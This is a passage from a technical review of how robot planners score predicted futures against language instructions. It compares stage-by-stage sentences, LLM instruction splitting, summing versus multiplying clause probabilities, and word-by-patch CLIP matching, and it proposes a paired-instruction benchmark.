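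| Target | Medium level | Hard level |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of the final state | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Pictures of the stages | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Sentence for the final state | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Sentences for the stages | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The same, reworded with familiar nouns | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| The same, reworded with unseen nouns | 0.09 | 0.06 |

Using a sentence for each stage raised success from 0.04 to 0.25, roughly matching or exceeding the result with a picture of the final state. With a single sentence, success barely improved even when episodes were lengthened to 30 steps.

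Part of this gain comes from splitting the task into stages, since a nearby target is easier for the planner to reach. Pictures of the stages also worked much better than one final picture. The remaining gap between stage sentences and stage pictures suggests that the head's targets are still inaccurate. The head also has a narrow vocabulary. Most of the improvement disappeared when the sentences used nouns absent from its training sentences, although the pusher could still usually reach a named zone.

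The researchers also compared ways of deciding when to change the sentence. One rule switched to the next sentence when the distance to the current target fell to a tenth of its initial value or stopped shrinking for three steps. It worked as well as the fixed schedule, with success rates of 0.29 and 0.23. Waiting until the simulator confirmed that the stage was complete gave success rates of only 0.04 and 0.08 with the one head they tested. Most pushes never quite met the condition for "halfway", so in those runs the planner never received the final sentence. A planner that checks each step with a strict yes-or-no score could get stuck in the same way.

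### Splitting instructions with a language model

A language model could write the stage sentences and split instructions that don't follow a template. In Berg and colleagues' pushing tasks, GPT-5.1's questions worked almost as well as the researchers' own, so the splitting itself seems to reduce performance only slightly on tasks this simple.

Splitting an instruction helps when it contains several requirements that make sense separately, but it does not help with a relation. A planner cannot score "the red block is on the blue block" one part at a time, because "there is a red block" and "there is a blue block" are both true whichever block is on top.

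For phrases that pick out an object, a generative VLM could process an image of the scene once and replace "the object that is neither a toy nor a container" with "the banana". The embedding score would then only have to match the scene to "the banana". This would be fast, since it takes one query per instruction, but any mistake the VLM makes with the negation would carry over to the planner.

### Adding or multiplying the scores of clauses

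After an instruction is split into parts, the planner has to combine their scores. For example, a scorer might give the probability that each clause of "put the cup on the plate and close the drawer" is true in a predicted future. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Predicted future | Cup on plate | Drawer closed | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: places the cup, leaves the drawer open | 0.98 | 0.20 | 1.18 | 0.20 |
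| B: probably does both | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.16 | 0.34 |

The sum ranks A, the half-finished task, above B because near-certainty about the cup makes up for the open drawer, while the product ranks B higher. If the two clauses are independent, the product is the probability that both are true, which is what "and" means. A negated clause is easy to include, since the probability that the cup is not on the plate is one minus the probability that it is.

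Multiplying the scores works only if they are real probabilities. If they are plain cosines, say 0.30 and 0.20 for A and 0.24 and 0.24 for B, the products are 0.060 and 0.058, so multiplication still chooses A, the half-finished task. Cosines vary within a narrow range, and there is no set value below which a clause counts as false. Comparing each description with competing ones, as Baumli and colleagues do, would bring the scores closer to probabilities.

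Products also become unreliable when a clause is still far from true. If the drawer is out of reach, the drawer clause might have a probability of 0.001 in one future and 0.003 in another purely by chance. That difference triples the product and would outweigh a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 for the cup clause. Early in a task, it may be better to score one clause at a time, as the WISER planner does. Neither a sum nor a product represents the order of the steps.

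### Comparing words with parts of the image

The remedies so far simplify the sentence but keep the single cosine. Kang and colleagues instead compute the cosine of every word with every image patch, using vectors from inside a frozen CLIP model. A small network then turns this table of cosines into one score. The table keeps the order of the words and the position of each patch, which a single vector can lose. Words such as "left of" match no particular patch, so the researchers replace the rows for these words with fixed patterns that the network can learn to recognise.

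They trained the network on about 20,000 examples. The table compares it with the CLIP model it builds on.

| Test | CLIP | Word-by-patch comparison | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which colour goes with which shape | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| Spatial relations (WhatsUp) | 31% | 64% | 25% |
| Negation (NegBench, COCO images) | 42% | 49% | 25% |

The gain was largest for spatial relations, as one would expect from a method that keeps positions. Accuracy on negation improved much less, perhaps because an absent object has no patch to match. Longer, more natural sentences are also difficult. On SugarCrepe's captions with swapped objects, accuracy rose only from 60% to 64%, even when a language model simplified the captions.

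GWM already predicts detailed tokens and compresses them only in its last stage, so a planner could compare the instruction with those tokens directly. It could also search with cosine similarity and pass a shortlist to a reranker, or use an embedding model trained to imitate a reranker, as *CORE* proposes. Such a model would add no time per future, so it is the most attractive option for a large search. But Kang and colleagues and *CORE* both used image-text benchmarks, so it is unknown how well their methods would rank a robot's possible futures.

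### A test with paired instructions

Researchers could use a simulator to measure how well planners handle negation, relations and multi-step instructions. They would pair each scene with two instructions that a poor scoring method would fail to distinguish, and include a correct motion for each instruction among the candidates.

- **Relations:** "put the red block on the blue block" and the reverse.
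- **Negation:** "pick up something that is a toy" and "pick up something that is not a toy", with at least six objects on the table and several of each kind.
- **Order:** "open the drawer, then move the cup" and the reverse, with the same final state.

A pair would count as solved only if the planner chose correctly for both instructions, which would make the result much easier to interpret. A score that ignores word order ranks the two stacks the same way for both stacking instructions, so a planner choosing between them would pick the same stack each time. It would be right exactly half the time but solve none of the pairs. Random guessing between two motions would solve a quarter of them. A built-in preference for one object, as there may have been for the banana, would not help either.

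The planner should score both the real outcomes, as in a true-future test, and the predicted ones. For the pairs that test order, the clips would have to cover the whole sequence. The researchers would run the same pairs with the whole instruction, with the instruction split by a language model, with multiplied probabilities and with a reranker. They should also vary the nouns, since Strohm and colleagues' head lost most of its gain when the nouns were unfamiliar.

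Both instructions in a pair can use the same predictions, so at the speed Li and colleagues measured, GWM could predict and score 16 motions in each of 200 scenes in under ten minutes. If scoring with the whole instruction solved most of the pairs, the single cosine would be good enough for such commands, and the narrow margins on the tabletop would matter less. If only the reranker solved most of them, the embedding would be losing the structure of the sentence, and a planner would need to compare the words with the predicted scene before compressing them.
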